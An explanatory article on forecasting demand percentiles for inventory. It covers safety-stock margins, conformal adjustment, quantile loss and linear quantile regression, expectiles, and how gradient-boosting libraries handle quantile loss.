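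Suppose an item sells two units on 10% of days and none on the rest. If it starts selling on 11% of days, its mean daily sales rise only from 0.20 to 0.22, but its 90th percentile jumps from 0 to 2. No single multiplier or margin applied to the mean gives the right percentile in both cases. Products with many periods of zero sales are common in retail. About 43% of the weekly sales figures were zero in the grocery data that *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) used for an inventory competition.

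### Why margins from past errors come out too small

The calculations so far treat the mean and spread as known. In practice the forecaster estimates both, which makes the margin too small in two ways.

#### Estimated means and standard deviations

The normal formula falls short even when demand really is normal with constant spread. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, consider a company that predicts demand over a lead time of L periods (the wait between ordering and delivery) from the average of the last M periods. The variance of its error is

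Lσ² + L²σ²/M.

The Lσ² term comes from random variation in future demand, and the other term comes from error in the estimated mean. That error is the same in every period of the lead time, so it accumulates instead of averaging out, and the second term grows with L². Traditional calculations leave this term out or add the variances of the one-period forecast errors as if the errors were independent.

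In one example, a company uses data from eight past periods and has a lead time of four periods and a coverage target of 95%. Adding up the one-period error variances gives coverage of only 92%, so the company runs out about 60% more often than intended. Across the cases examined, traditional methods produced safety stocks up to 30% too low.

When the standard deviation is also estimated, Prak and colleagues show that the company should replace z with the corresponding quantile of Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. With eight observations, the 95% value rises from 1.64 to 1.89. Together, the two corrections make the margin 41% larger than zσ√L.

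#### Training residuals

Flexible models cause a more serious problem. A forecaster might fit a mean model and use the 90th percentile of its residuals on the same data as the margin. But fitting makes these residuals small partly by matching chance variation that will not recur, so errors on new cases are larger and the margin is too small.

In a least-squares fit with n training cases, d inputs and noise variance σ², the average squared training residual is about σ²(1 − d/n). If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the average squared error on a new case is about σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)). With 100 cases and 10 inputs, these are 0.90σ² and 1.11σ², so a margin set from the training residuals for a 10% exceedance rate gives a rate of about 12%. With 50 inputs, they are 0.50σ² and 2.02σ², and the rate is about 26%.

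Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, ran simulations with 100 training cases and between 5 and 200 inputs. They placed two-sided margins around the predictions and aimed for 90% coverage. When they took the margins from training residuals, coverage fell steadily as they added inputs. It reached zero at 100 inputs, because the model then fitted the training data perfectly and left residuals of zero. Margins taken from cases left out of the fitting kept coverage at about 90% throughout. They also tested ridge regression, random forests and neural networks on three real data sets, with 200 training cases each, and margins from training residuals again generally gave too little coverage.

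### How well a tuned margin can do

The best case for building on a mean forecast uses held-out data to set the margin. The forecaster fits the mean model on one part of the data, calculates residuals on another, and takes their τth quantile as the margin. This requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, and the mean model does not have to be accurate, because the margin becomes larger or smaller to offset bias. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, the forecast meets its marginal target, apart from sampling error, and conformal prediction, a formal version of this procedure, guarantees this for finite samples.

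A forecaster who only needs to meet the target exceedance rate overall, and expects the mix of cases to stay the same, does not need a separate model for the percentile. They can also use the same mean model for several percentiles and for budget totals.

Ordering from a mean forecast plus a simple margin can also work well when money is at stake. Szabłowski won a retail inventory competition covering 599 combinations of store and product. He predicted mean demand with gradient-boosted trees (a model that adds up many small decision trees) and added a buffer based on a normal safety factor and the square root of predicted demand. A unit of lost sales cost five times as much as holding a unit for a week. In a simple one-period calculation, that implies a quantile level of 0.83, where the normal formula's error is often smaller than at 0.99. The square root would be right for Poisson-like demand,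 but in the running example's shop, tuning such a buffer gives exceedance rates of almost 0% on quiet days and 20% on busy ones. The competition result does not show that each product met a target exceedance rate.

#### Adding a model of the spread

A forecaster who wants the right rate for each kind of case can add a separate model of the spread. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) describes the usual procedure:

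1. Fit a model of the mean on the training data.
2. Fit another model that predicts the absolute size of its residuals from the inputs.
3. Divide each held-out residual by its predicted size.
4. Take the required quantile of these scaled residuals, and multiply it by the predicted size for each new case.

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) also uses this scaling to make the margin vary with the inputs while keeping the overall guarantee.

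The held-out step estimates the right number of scaled residuals from the data, so the method needs weaker assumptions than the textbook formula. The noise need not be normal, and Dewolf and colleagues show that the spread model can be wrong by a constant factor. If it predicts a fifth of the true spread everywhere, the tuned number is five times as large and the forecasts are unchanged. An error in the mean also does no harm if it is proportional to the spread. The model does have to get the *relative* spread of different cases right.

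One test used simulated data whose standard deviation was always 10% of the mean, with two-sided ranges meant to cover 90% of outcomes. A constant margin covered 95% of outcomes in the third of cases with the lowest variance and 86% in the third with the highest. Scaling the margin by the true spread brought coverage to about 90% in every group.

A rough model of the spread only partly fixes the problem. Suppose the shop's model predicts standard deviations of 15 on quiet days and 50 on busy days, when the true values are 10 and 60. After tuning, demand exceeds the stock on 3.8% of quiet days and 16.2% of busy days. These rates are closer to the 10% target than the 0.5% and 19.5% from the multiplier, but still well off.

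Spread is also harder to estimate than the mean, and its errors are harder to detect. The forecaster sees only one outcome for each case, which is little evidence of how much that outcome could have varied. Dewolf and colleagues used a deliberately wrong spread model and sorted the cases into three groups by its predictions. The scaled margin covered between 89% and 93% of each group, while the constant margin appeared perfect, covering 90.5% of each. The wrong predictions had mixed low-variance and high-variance cases, so the fault no longer showed up in the groups' coverage. It therefore helps to also check groups defined in other ways, such as by product or day of the week.

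#### Spread that changes over time

The spread of forecast errors can also change from week to week. Trapero and colleagues modeled this with GARCH, a method from finance that predicts the next variance from the latest squared error and the previous variance estimate. In one simulation, GARCH and a constant margin produced similar numbers of stockouts, but the constant margin left much more demand unmet in volatile periods and resulted in more stock in calm ones.

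On the manufacturer's data, the better method depended on the forecast horizon. For one week of demand, the main problem was the shape of the error distribution, and estimating it without assuming normality generally came closest to the targets. For four weeks, the main problem was variance that changed over time, which tests detected in 99% of products, compared with 28% at one week. GARCH came closest to the targets at the four-week horizon.

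Better margins can also reduce inventory. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues replaced their company's rule with a method that chooses an error distribution for each product and scales it with the forecast. In a simulation using a year of data they had set aside, average inventory fell by 9.9%. The share of demand met did not fall significantly, but the share of weeks without a stockout fell slightly. They changed several parts of the calculation at once, and the scaling helped only some products, mostly those whose error variance depended strongly on the forecast.

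#### When the shape changes too

A spread model cannot help if the *shape* of the noise depends on the inputs. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) gives an example in which the average absolute error is the same for every input but the error quantiles vary. A perfect spread model then predicts a constant, so the method uses the same margin for every input.

For example, suppose half of a shop's products have normal errors and half have errors shaped like an exponential distribution, all with a standard deviation of 10. For a 1% exceedance rate, the correct margin above the mean forecast is 23.3 for the normal products and 36.1 for the others. A single margin tuned to a 1% rate across all products would be about 29.9. Demand would then exceed the forecast plus margin 0.14% of the time for the normal products and 1.9% of the time for the others. Dewolf and colleagues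 found a similar failure when they simulated outcomes from a mixture of two distributions. Coverage differed between groups even when they used the true mean and standard deviation.

A location-scale model assumes that the gaps between all percentiles grow in the same proportion, which can be tested. If the distance from the median to the 90th percentile doubles from one kind of case to another, the distance from the 10th percentile to the median must double too. Arellano notes that studies of how earnings vary with education and work experience have found this assumption too restrictive.

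## The quantile loss and linear quantile regression

All the adjustments above start from a mean and assume something about how outcomes vary around it. A forecaster can avoid that step by training the model on a loss whose expected value is lowest at the percentile itself. For a forecast z and an outcome y, the quantile loss at level τ is

- τ × (y − z) if the outcome is above the forecast, and
- (1 − τ) × (z − y) if the outcome is at or below it.

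At τ = 0.9, forecasting ten units too low gives a loss of 9, and forecasting ten units too high gives a loss of 1. If u is the residual y − z, the definition shortens to ρτ(u) = u(τ − 1(u < 0)), where 1(u < 0) is 1 for a negative residual and 0 otherwise. The quantile loss is also called the pinball loss, or the check loss because its graph looks like a check mark.

### Why the minimum is at the quantile

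Suppose the forecaster raises z slightly. The loss grows at rate 1 − τ for every outcome at or below z, which has probability F(z), and shrinks at rate τ for every outcome above z, which has probability 1 − F(z). The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ)F(z) − τ(1 − F(z)) = F(z) − τ.

As the forecast z increases, the expected loss falls while coverage F(z) is below τ and rises once coverage is above τ, so the loss is lowest where F(z) = τ. If no outcomes fall between two values, F can equal τ across the gap. Every forecast in the gap then has the same expected loss, and by convention the quantile is the lowest of these forecasts. Gneiting notes that the result requires only a finite mean.

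The same thing happens in a sample. Take the values 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 with τ = 0.7:

| Forecast | Units under-forecast | Units over-forecast | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14 = 7.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 + 9 + 7 + 4 = 30 | 0.3 × 30 = 9.0 |

Between neighboring values, the total changes at a constant rate equal to the number of values at or below the forecast minus nτ. Here nτ is 3.5, so the rate is −0.5 between 5 and 8 and +0.5 between 8 and 12, and the minimum is at 8. As with the median, extreme values have little influence. If the largest value were 100 instead of 12, the best forecast would still be 8. At τ = 0.6, nτ is 3, so the rate between 5 and 8 is zero and the total is 8.0 for every forecast from 5 to 8.

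RMSE ranks the shop's correct percentiles behind four of the other five forecasts in the table below. The average quantile loss at τ = 0.9 puts them first:

| Stock on quiet / busy days | Overall exceedance rate | RMSE | Average quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112.8 / 276.9 (conditional 90th percentiles) | 10% | 69.9 | 6.1 |
| 125.8 / 251.6 (1.258 × mean) | 10% | 59.3 | 7.1 |
| 106.4 / 238.4 (half the correct margin) | 26% | 51.1 | 7.8 |
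| 250.5 / 250.5 (constant percentile) | 10% | 120 | 13.4 |
| 100 / 200 (conditional means) | 50% | 43.0 | 14.0 |
| 150 / 150 (overall mean) | 40% | 66.0 | 28.4 |

Three of these forecasts have an overall exceedance rate of 10%, but their losses range from 6.1 to 13.4 because the loss also depends on how well a forecast uses the inputs. A low quantile loss also does not guarantee the right exceedance rate. Demand exceeds the forecast with half the correct margin on 26% of days, yet that forecast has a much lower loss than the constant percentile.

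### Choosing the level from costs

Some forecasters know what errors cost but have no target exceedance rate. Inventory researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs a and each unsold unit costs b. Stocking one more unit saves a if demand exceeds the current stock, and costs b otherwise. The two balance when

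a(1 − F(z)) = bF(z), or F(z) = a/(a + b).

The cost-minimizing stock is therefore the quantile at τ = a/(a + b). Yuan and Wang (2026) show in *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* that the average cost equals (a + b) times the average quantile loss at this level, so minimizing one minimizes the other. For example, if a shop buys a product for $4, sells it for $10 and gets $1 back for each leftover, each unit short costs $6 in lost profit and each leftover costs $3, so the best level is 6/9, or about 0.67. In *Quantile Regression*, Koenker gives an example where an underestimate costs three times as much as an overestimate, which makes the 75th percentile the best estimate.

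The rule also gives the cost ratio that a chosen target implies. A 10% exceedance rate makes sense on cost grounds if a missing unit costs nine times as much as a surplus one. The online grocers' service levels of 97% to 99% imply ratios between about 32 and 99, which may be reasonable if one missing item can lose the sale of a whole basket.

*Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that a quantile remains the best forecast under generalized piecewise linear losses, a wider family in which costs need not be proportional to the number of units. Some realistic costs fall outside this family. If each stockout costs a fixed amount regardless of its size, the best stock also depends on the density of demand, and no single quantile level is right for every product.

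#### When stockouts hide demand

Retailers often record sales rather than demand, and sales cannot exceed stock. Suppose a shop has always stocked 100 units on quiet days, and demand exceeds 100 on half of those days. The 90th percentile of its recorded sales is then 100, so a model trained on those records recommends stocking 100 again, even though demand exceeds that half the time.

*Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (Van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026) proposes a modified quantile loss that uses past order quantities to correct for this. This correction relies on two conditions. Given the inputs, demand must not depend on how much the shop stocked, and past stocks must sometimes have been large enough to reveal demand around the target quantile. The shop that always stocked 100 fails the second condition, so no change to the loss could recover its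 90th percentile without further assumptions. The problem is worse at high quantile levels, because stockouts most often hide the upper part of the distribution.

### Linear quantile regression

Without inputs, a forecaster can find a percentile by sorting past outcomes and counting. Sorting is little help with inputs such as temperature and price, because few cases share the same values. But the minimization extends easily. In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) replaced the single number z with a linear function of the inputs,

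qτ(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

and chose the coefficients that minimize the total quantile loss, Σ ρτ(yᵢ − qτ(xᵢ)). Each level has its own coefficients.

At τ = 0.5, linear quantile regression minimizes the sum of absolute errors, a method older than least squares. In the mid-18th century, Roger Boscovich fitted a line to measurements of the earth's shape by minimizing absolute errors, with the condition that the errors sum to zero. Francis Edgeworth dropped that condition in 1888. As far as Koenker knows, nobody had considered regression for quantiles other than the median before he and Bassett did in the 1970s.

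#### Finding the coefficients

Least squares has an explicit solution because squared error is smooth. The total quantile loss has a corner wherever the line passes through a data point, so setting its derivative to zero does not work directly. Instead, software can solve a linear program, which means minimizing a linear function subject to linear constraints. Let uᵢ be the amount by which the forecast is too low in case i, and vᵢ the amount by which it is too high. The problem is then to minimize

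τ Σuᵢ + (1 − τ) Σvᵢ

subject to qτ(xᵢ) + uᵢ − vᵢ = yᵢ for every case, with uᵢ and vᵢ at least zero. At the minimum, uᵢ and vᵢ are never both positive. If they were, lowering each by one unit would still satisfy the constraint and would reduce the total by τ + (1 − τ) = 1.

Linear programs have solutions at the corners of the region that the constraints allow. In quantile regression, a corner is a fit that passes exactly through as many data points as there are coefficients. Koenker's textbook illustrates this with Boscovich's five measurements, which give ten lines through pairs of points. Only four of these lines are solutions for some level τ. For τ below 0.21, the best line passes through the measurements from Quito and Rome, and for τ above 0.78 it passes through those from Lapland and the Cape of Good Hope.

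*Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression* (2026) studies a method that adjusts the coefficients slightly after each case, for data that arrive continuously. When the forecast is a single number and τ = 0.9, such a method raises it after an exceedance by nine times as much as it lowers it otherwise. The increases and decreases cancel out when one outcome in ten exceeds the forecast.

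### The exceedance rate in the training data

A least-squares fit with an intercept has training residuals that average zero. Quantile regression has a similar property for the exceedance rate. Suppose N of the n training cases lie below the fitted line and Z lie exactly on it. Raising the intercept slightly changes the total loss at rate N + Z − nτ, and lowering it changes the loss at rate nτ − N. Neither rate can be negative at the minimum, so

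N ≤ nτ ≤ N + Z.

Unless the data contain coincidences such as repeated values, a model with p coefficients passes through at most p cases. The training exceedance rate therefore lies between 1 − τ − p/n and 1 − τ. With 250 days, five coefficients and τ = 0.9, demand exceeds the fitted line on 20 to 25 days, or 8% to 10% of the time. If outcomes come in whole units, many cases can lie exactly on the line, so the rate can fall below this range.

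The argument requires an intercept, because without one the forecaster cannot shift the whole line. It still holds when a penalty shrinks the other coefficients, as in Yuan and Wang's method, as long as the penalty does not apply to the intercept.

Each of the other inputs adds a similar condition. Koenker shows that with a yes/no input, the problem splits into two ordinary sample quantiles. If the shop has 125 days of each kind, its 90th-percentile stock for each kind is the 113th-lowest demand, and demand exceeds it on 12 days (9.6%). For a numerical input such as temperature, Arellano's conditions for the minimum imply that exceedances have no linear correlation with the input, apart from the small effect of cases exactly on the fitted line. This is weaker than conditional calibration, because an exceedance rate that is too high at both extremes of the input and too low in the middle can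 still have zero correlation with it.

These properties hold only for the cases used in fitting, and new outcomes tend to exceed the forecasts more often.

### Slopes that change with the level

In the running example, let x be 0 on quiet days and 1 on busy days. The correct percentile at any level is then

qτ(x) = (100 + 10z) + (100 + 50z)x,

where z = Φ⁻¹(τ), the number of standard deviations from the normal formula. The slope is the difference between busy and quiet days, and it increases with the level:

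| Level τ | Intercept (quiet days) | Slope | Busy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.2 | 35.9 | 123.1 |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 |
| 0.9 | 112.8 | 164.1 | 276.9 |
| 0.99 | 123.3 | 216.3 | 339.6 |

A least-squares model has a single slope of 100, which is correct for the mean and too small for every percentile above it. Quantile regression at τ = 0.9 estimates the slope of 164.1 without a separate model of the spread. If demand had the same spread on both kinds of day, the slope would be 100 at every quantile level and only the intercept would depend on τ.

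Comparing slopes can therefore test whether a fixed margin is adequate. The manual for Koenker's R software, *Package ‘quantreg’* (2025), describes a test of whether slopes are equal across levels, based on work he and Bassett published in 1982. A clear difference is evidence against a fixed margin, but finding none is only weak evidence for one when there are few data, especially at high levels.

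The method also allows the shape of the distribution to change with the inputs. Each quantile level has its own coefficients, so the upper tail can stretch while the lower tail stays where it is. But lines fitted separately at different levels can cross.

Quantile regression also makes transformed outcomes easier to work with. An increasing transformation such as the logarithm preserves the order of outcomes, so the 90th percentile of log demand is the logarithm of the 90th percentile of demand. A forecaster can fit the model to log demand and convert the result back without the bias correction that Fissler and colleagues needed for their mean model. Modeling log demand is useful when inputs have a proportional effect, such as a promotion that raises the high percentiles of every product's demand by 30%.

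### How precisely data determine a high percentile

An estimated percentile varies from sample to sample. For n independent cases without inputs, Arellano gives its large-sample variance as

τ(1 − τ)/(n f²),

where f is the density of the outcome at the quantile, meaning the probability per unit of the outcome near that point. The formula follows from the noise in an observed exceedance rate, which has variance τ(1 − τ)/n. Where outcomes are sparse, the forecast has to move a long way to change the rate by one percentage point, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in units.

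Moving into the tail makes τ(1 − τ) smaller, which reduces the variance, but f usually falls faster. The table gives n times the variance for a normal outcome with standard deviation 1. It also shows the textbook estimate, which adds z sample standard deviations to the sample mean.

| Level τ | Sample percentile | Sample mean + z standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 1.82 |
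| 0.95 | 4.47 | 2.35 |
| 0.99 | 13.9 | 3.71 |

For comparison, n times the variance of the sample mean is 1, so estimating the 90th percentile as precisely as the mean takes about three times as much data, and the 99th percentile about fourteen times as much.

With 125 busy days, the shop's estimates have standard errors of 5.4 units for mean demand, 9.2 units for the 90th percentile and about 20 units for the 99th. An error of 9.2 units at the 90th percentile changes the true exceedance rate by about 2.7 percentage points. So even with the right loss and inputs, a fitted stock level could easily have a true exceedance rate of 7% or 13% on busy days.

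The normal formula is more precise than the sample percentile if demand is normal, because it uses every observation to estimate the mean and standard deviation. But more data will not correct the error from assuming the wrong shape. For an exponential outcome with a mean of 1, the formula puts the 99th percentile 1.28 too low however large the sample. The sample percentile has a standard error of 0.31 with 1,000 cases, and this keeps shrinking as the sample grows. The normal formula can be the better choice for a small sample even when demand is only roughly normal, but its advantage shrinks as data accumulate.

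In a regression, the variance also depends on how the inputs vary and on the density at each input value. The forecaster has to estimate this density. Arellano describes a simple method of counting the training cases within a small distance h of the fitted line and dividing their share by 2h. At τ = 0.99 there may be only a handful of such cases, which makes the standard errors unreliable.

### What the model estimates when the true percentile is not linear

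Quantile regression does not require the noise to follow a particular distribution. Minimizing the quantile loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation with asymmetric Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharp peak and a different exponential tail on each side. Few real outcomes have noise like this, but *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) points out that the loss still targets the true conditional quantile if the model can represent it.

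A straight line often cannot. Suppose that temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees are equally common and that demand for a product only rises on the hottest days. Demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10 at each temperature, and its true 90th percentiles are 100, 100 and 130. With unlimited data, linear quantile regression gives the following:

| Temperature | True 90th percentile | Fitted line | Exceedance rate |
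|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 100 | 97.7 | 14.7% |
| 20° | 100 | 112.7 | 0.5% |
| 30° | 130 | 127.7 | 14.7% |

The intercept ensures that the overall exceedance rate is 10%. Exceedances are also uncorrelated with temperature, but the rate is far from 10% at all three temperatures. Adding a separate coefficient for hot days, or the square of temperature, would fix this. The model would still be linear in its coefficients, so the same linear program could fit it. Choosing such terms by hand gets harder as the number of inputs grows, which is one reason to use trees.

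In what sense is the fitted line the best one? Least squares gives the straight line with the smallest average squared distance from the conditional mean, even if the mean is curved. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, proved a similar result for quantiles. With unlimited data, the coefficients minimize

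E[w(X) · (fitted line − true conditional quantile)²].

The weight w(X) is an average of the outcome's density between the true quantile and the line, weighted towards points near the true quantile. If the line is close to the true quantile, w(X) is about half the density there. In a location-scale model that density is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so the line fits most closely where outcomes vary least. A shop may want the opposite, since most of its unmet demand comes from volatile days.

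The half-density approximation fails when the line is far from the true quantile. For example, suppose the model for the running example's shop does not have the kind of day as an input, so it must forecast the same number every day. Half-density weights would give quiet days six times the weight of other days, which leads to a stock of about 136. The loss is actually lowest at a stock of 250.5, because quiet-day demand is almost never far above 112.8, so its average density between 112.8 and the forecast is low.

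The weights made little difference when Angrist and colleagues used 1980 US census data to predict the log earnings of men aged 40 to 49 from years of schooling. The sample was large enough to calculate the earnings percentiles separately for each amount of schooling. At all five quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, the quantile regression line was very close to a line fitted directly to those percentiles, and both lines described the percentiles reasonably well. This is reassuring for a single input with a fairly stable density, but less so for demand data whose spread varies widely.

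### Expectiles

Squaring the errors while keeping the asymmetric weights gives a different result. The loss is then

- τ × (y − z)² if the outcome is above the forecast, and
- (1 − τ) × (z − y)² otherwise.

The τ-expectile, which the economists Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987, is the forecast that minimizes the expected asymmetric squared loss. It is easy to mistake for a quantile because both are set by a level between 0 and 1 and rise with it. At τ = 0.5, the expectile is the mean.

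Setting the derivative to zero gives

τ × E[max(Y − z, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(z − Y, 0)].

A quantile depends on how often outcomes fall on each side of the forecast, but an expectile also depends on how far away they are. *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) describes the τ-expectile as the value for which the outcomes below it account for a share τ of the average distance to all outcomes. For the shop, the 0.9-expectile is the stock at which the expected surplus is nine times the expected unmet demand.

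For a normal outcome, the 0.9-expectile is 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.28 for the 90th percentile. Outcomes exceed it just under 19.5% of the time, almost twice the 10% rate for the 90th percentile. The rate also depends on the distribution, and is 25% for a uniform outcome, where all values in a range are equally likely, and 13% for an exponential one.

A forecaster could try to correct for this by choosing a higher expectile level. Otto-Sobotka and Kneib give a formula for the level at which a given value is the expectile in *enorm {expectreg}*, the documentation for an R package. For a normal outcome, the 90th percentile is the 0.966-expectile, so training at that level would give the shop the right stock on both quiet and busy days. The required level is 0.933 for an exponential outcome and 0.988 for a uniform one.

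A single level therefore works only if the shape of the distribution is the same for every input, as it is in a location-scale model. Bergstrand, Clance and Santos Silva note in *Poisson-based expectiles* that every expectile of a single distribution matches some quantile, but that conditional expectiles and conditional quantiles do not correspond except in special cases. A forecaster who trains on asymmetric squared error to meet an exceedance target therefore again assumes that the noise has the same shape for every input.

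## Quantile loss in gradient-boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees can follow a curved percentile automatically, whereas a linear model can do so only if the forecaster adds the right terms by hand. A regression tree sorts cases by yes/no questions about the inputs, such as whether the temperature is above 25 degrees, and assigns the same number to every case in a final group (a leaf). Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.

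The open-source libraries scikit-learn, LightGBM and XGBoost can all train gradient-boosted trees on the quantile loss. The loss is awkward for boosting because it is piecewise linear, and the libraries do not all handle this the same way.

### One round of boosting

Suppose the shop in the running example trains a model at τ = 0.9, with plenty of past data and the kind of day as the only input. The first round has five steps:

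1. The model starts with the same forecast for every day, the overall 90th percentile of 250.5.
2. The algorithm calculates the gradient for each past day, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast. It is −0.9 if demand was above the forecast and 0.1 otherwise.
3. It fits a small tree to the negative gradients, which separates quiet days from busy ones.
4. It gives each leaf the 90th percentile of its residuals, which is −137.7 for quiet days and +26.4 for busy days.
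5. It multiplies these values by the learning rate, a small number such as 0.1, and adds them to the forecasts. The new forecasts are 236.7 for quiet days and 253.1 for busy days.

Each further round with the same split closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After 50 rounds, both forecasts are within one unit of the correct 112.8 and 276.9. The small learning rate slows training so that no single tree has much influence.

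The gradient takes only two values, however large the error. In a test case from XGBoost's source code (*test_quantile_obj.cc*), τ is 0.6, the forecasts are 1, 2 and 3, and the outcomes are 3, 2 and 1. The gradients are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so an exact forecast and one that is two units too high have the same gradient.

What can a tree learn from two values? If a share e of the cases in a group exceeds the forecast, the average negative gradient in the group is

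eτ − (1 − e)(1 − τ) = e − (1 − τ),

which is the group's exceedance rate minus the target. At a forecast of 250.5, this is −0.1 for quiet days and +0.1 for busy ones. The tree therefore looks for groups of cases in which outcomes exceed the forecast too often or too rarely, so each round searches for a failure of conditional calibration.

The size of the forecast error does not affect how the tree splits the data. If demand never exceeds the starting forecast of 250.5 on either of two kinds of day, separating them gives no gain in the first round, even if the forecast should fall by 20 units on one and 140 on the other. Later trees can separate them once the forecast has fallen far enough for demand to exceed it on one kind of day.

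### Why the usual leaf value fails

Boosting libraries usually set leaf values with Newton's method, which uses the loss's second derivative as well as its gradient. Sluijterman, Kreuwel and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss*, give the formula for a leaf as

−Σgᵢ / (Σhᵢ + λ).

Here gᵢ is the gradient for case i, hᵢ is the second derivative, and λ is a penalty that shrinks the leaf values. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes and so, for a given gradient, how far away the minimum is. With half the squared error as the loss, gᵢ is minus the residual and hᵢ is 1, so if λ is zero, the formula gives the average residual, which is the correction that minimizes squared error in the leaf.

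The slope of the quantile loss is constant on each side of the outcome and jumps where the forecast equals the outcome. The second derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at that point, where it does not exist. The formula divides by zero when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 it gives the sum of the negative gradients, which grows with the number of cases in the leaf and does not depend on the size of their errors.

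Setting every hᵢ to 1 avoids the division by zero, but the step is still the wrong size because it doesn't scale with the residuals. Suppose a leaf contains residuals of −4, −1, 0.5, 2 and 9, and τ = 0.7. The negative gradient is 0.7 for each of the three positive residuals and −0.3 for each of the two negative ones, so the average is 0.3. If the outcomes were in cents instead of dollars, the residuals would be 100 times as large, but the average would still be 0.3. In the shop's model, with a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast for quiet days would fall by only 0.01 units a round, so it would need more than 13,000 rounds to fall by 137.7.

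Resetting the leaf to the τ-quantile of its residuals solves the problem. The 0.7-quantile of the five residuals is 2 in dollars and 200 in cents. This value minimizes the total quantile loss in the leaf, because finding the best single correction for a leaf is the same task as finding the best forecast without inputs. The algorithm uses the gradients only to choose which cases share a leaf.

### How the three libraries set leaf values

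Scikit-learn's `GradientBoostingRegressor` and LightGBM both reset the leaves this way. LightGBM does so for its built-in quantile objective, but a custom objective supplies only gradients and second derivatives, so its trees keep their Newton values. In *I cannot reproduce results of quantile regression when using a custom metric*, HowardRiddiough (2023) reported that his own quantile loss gave different forecasts from the built-in one, and a LightGBM maintainer explained the reset to him.

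Another user in the discussion had tried multiplying the gradients by the size of the error. This gives the gradient of asymmetric squared error, so the model predicts an expectile instead of a quantile.

XGBoost added the quantile loss in version 2.0 (September 2023). According to XGBoost's *Releases*, it used "adaptive trees" because the loss has no proper second derivative. For each leaf, the code in XGBoost's *adaptive.cc* (2022) subtracts the current forecast from each outcome and stores the requested quantile of the differences. LightGBM resets its leaves the same way.

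XGBoost dropped this method in version 3.4.0, released on August 4, 2026. According to XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* (2026), quantile regression and absolute error now use smooth approximations instead of line searches to determine leaf values. The developers do not name the approximation there. Tutorials and papers that describe XGBoost's leaf reset are therefore out of date, and a model retrained after an upgrade may give different forecasts from the same data.

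| Library | Leaf value under the quantile loss | Several levels at once |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | τ-quantile of the leaf's residuals | Separate model for each level |
| LightGBM | τ-quantile of the leaf's residuals | Separate model for each level |
| XGBoost 2.0 to 3.3 | τ-quantile of the leaf's residuals | One model, by default with separate trees for each level |
| XGBoost 3.4 | Value from a smooth approximation | One model, by default with separate trees for each level |

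Smoothing may be attractive because resetting a leaf requires finding the quantile of all its residuals, which is difficult when the data is split across several machines. According to XGBoost's documentation before the change, distributed training with absolute error used the average of the machines' leaf values, which is not guaranteed to be optimal. The average of several medians generally differs from the median of all the data.

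Resetting also interferes with monotone constraints, which force a forecast to move in only one direction as an input rises. A retailer might require that the demand forecast never increases with price. The algorithm enforces the constraint while it grows the tree, and the reset then overwrites the leaf values. The bug report *Monotone constraint with Quantile distribution does not work correctly* (2020) showed LightGBM forecasts that violated the constraint. In a later forum thread, *Quantile loss function in lightGBM*, a user who combined quantile loss with a monotone constraint got an error message with an instruction to disable the constraint.

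XGBoost has other objectives that a forecaster might mistake for quantile regression. Version 3.3 added an expectile loss, and the development documentation for version 3.5 describes an objective that predicts a mean and a variance under a normal distribution. Using that objective to forecast a high percentile means applying the textbook normal formula.

### Smoothing the loss

The quantile loss for a single case has no curvature, but its average over many cases does. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the forecast z is F(z) − τ, where F is the outcome's cumulative distribution function and τ is the target quantile level. The second derivative is therefore the outcome's density at z. A smooth approximation recovers this curvature by rounding the corner in each case's loss.

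Earlier approximations did not suit XGBoost. One replaced the corner with a short parabola, but its second derivative is zero for all larger residuals, so training needed a large λ and became very slow. Another has a second derivative that is always positive but shrinks exponentially as the residual grows. Sluijterman and colleagues designed the arctan loss to shrink more slowly. For a residual u, it is

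(τ − 0.5 + arctan(u/s)/π) × u + s/π,

where s controls the amount of smoothing. As s approaches zero, the formula approaches the quantile loss. Its second derivative is

(2/(πs)) × (1 + (u/s)²)⁻².

With s = 0.1 and a residual of 2, this is about 1,900 times the second derivative of the exponential version.

The area under this second-derivative curve is 1, so its average over the cases in a leaf is a standard kind of density estimate, which counts residuals near zero and gives the closest ones the most weight. With λ = 0, the Newton step is therefore roughly the error in the leaf's exceedance rate divided by the estimated density, which is a sensible way to convert that error into the units of the forecast.

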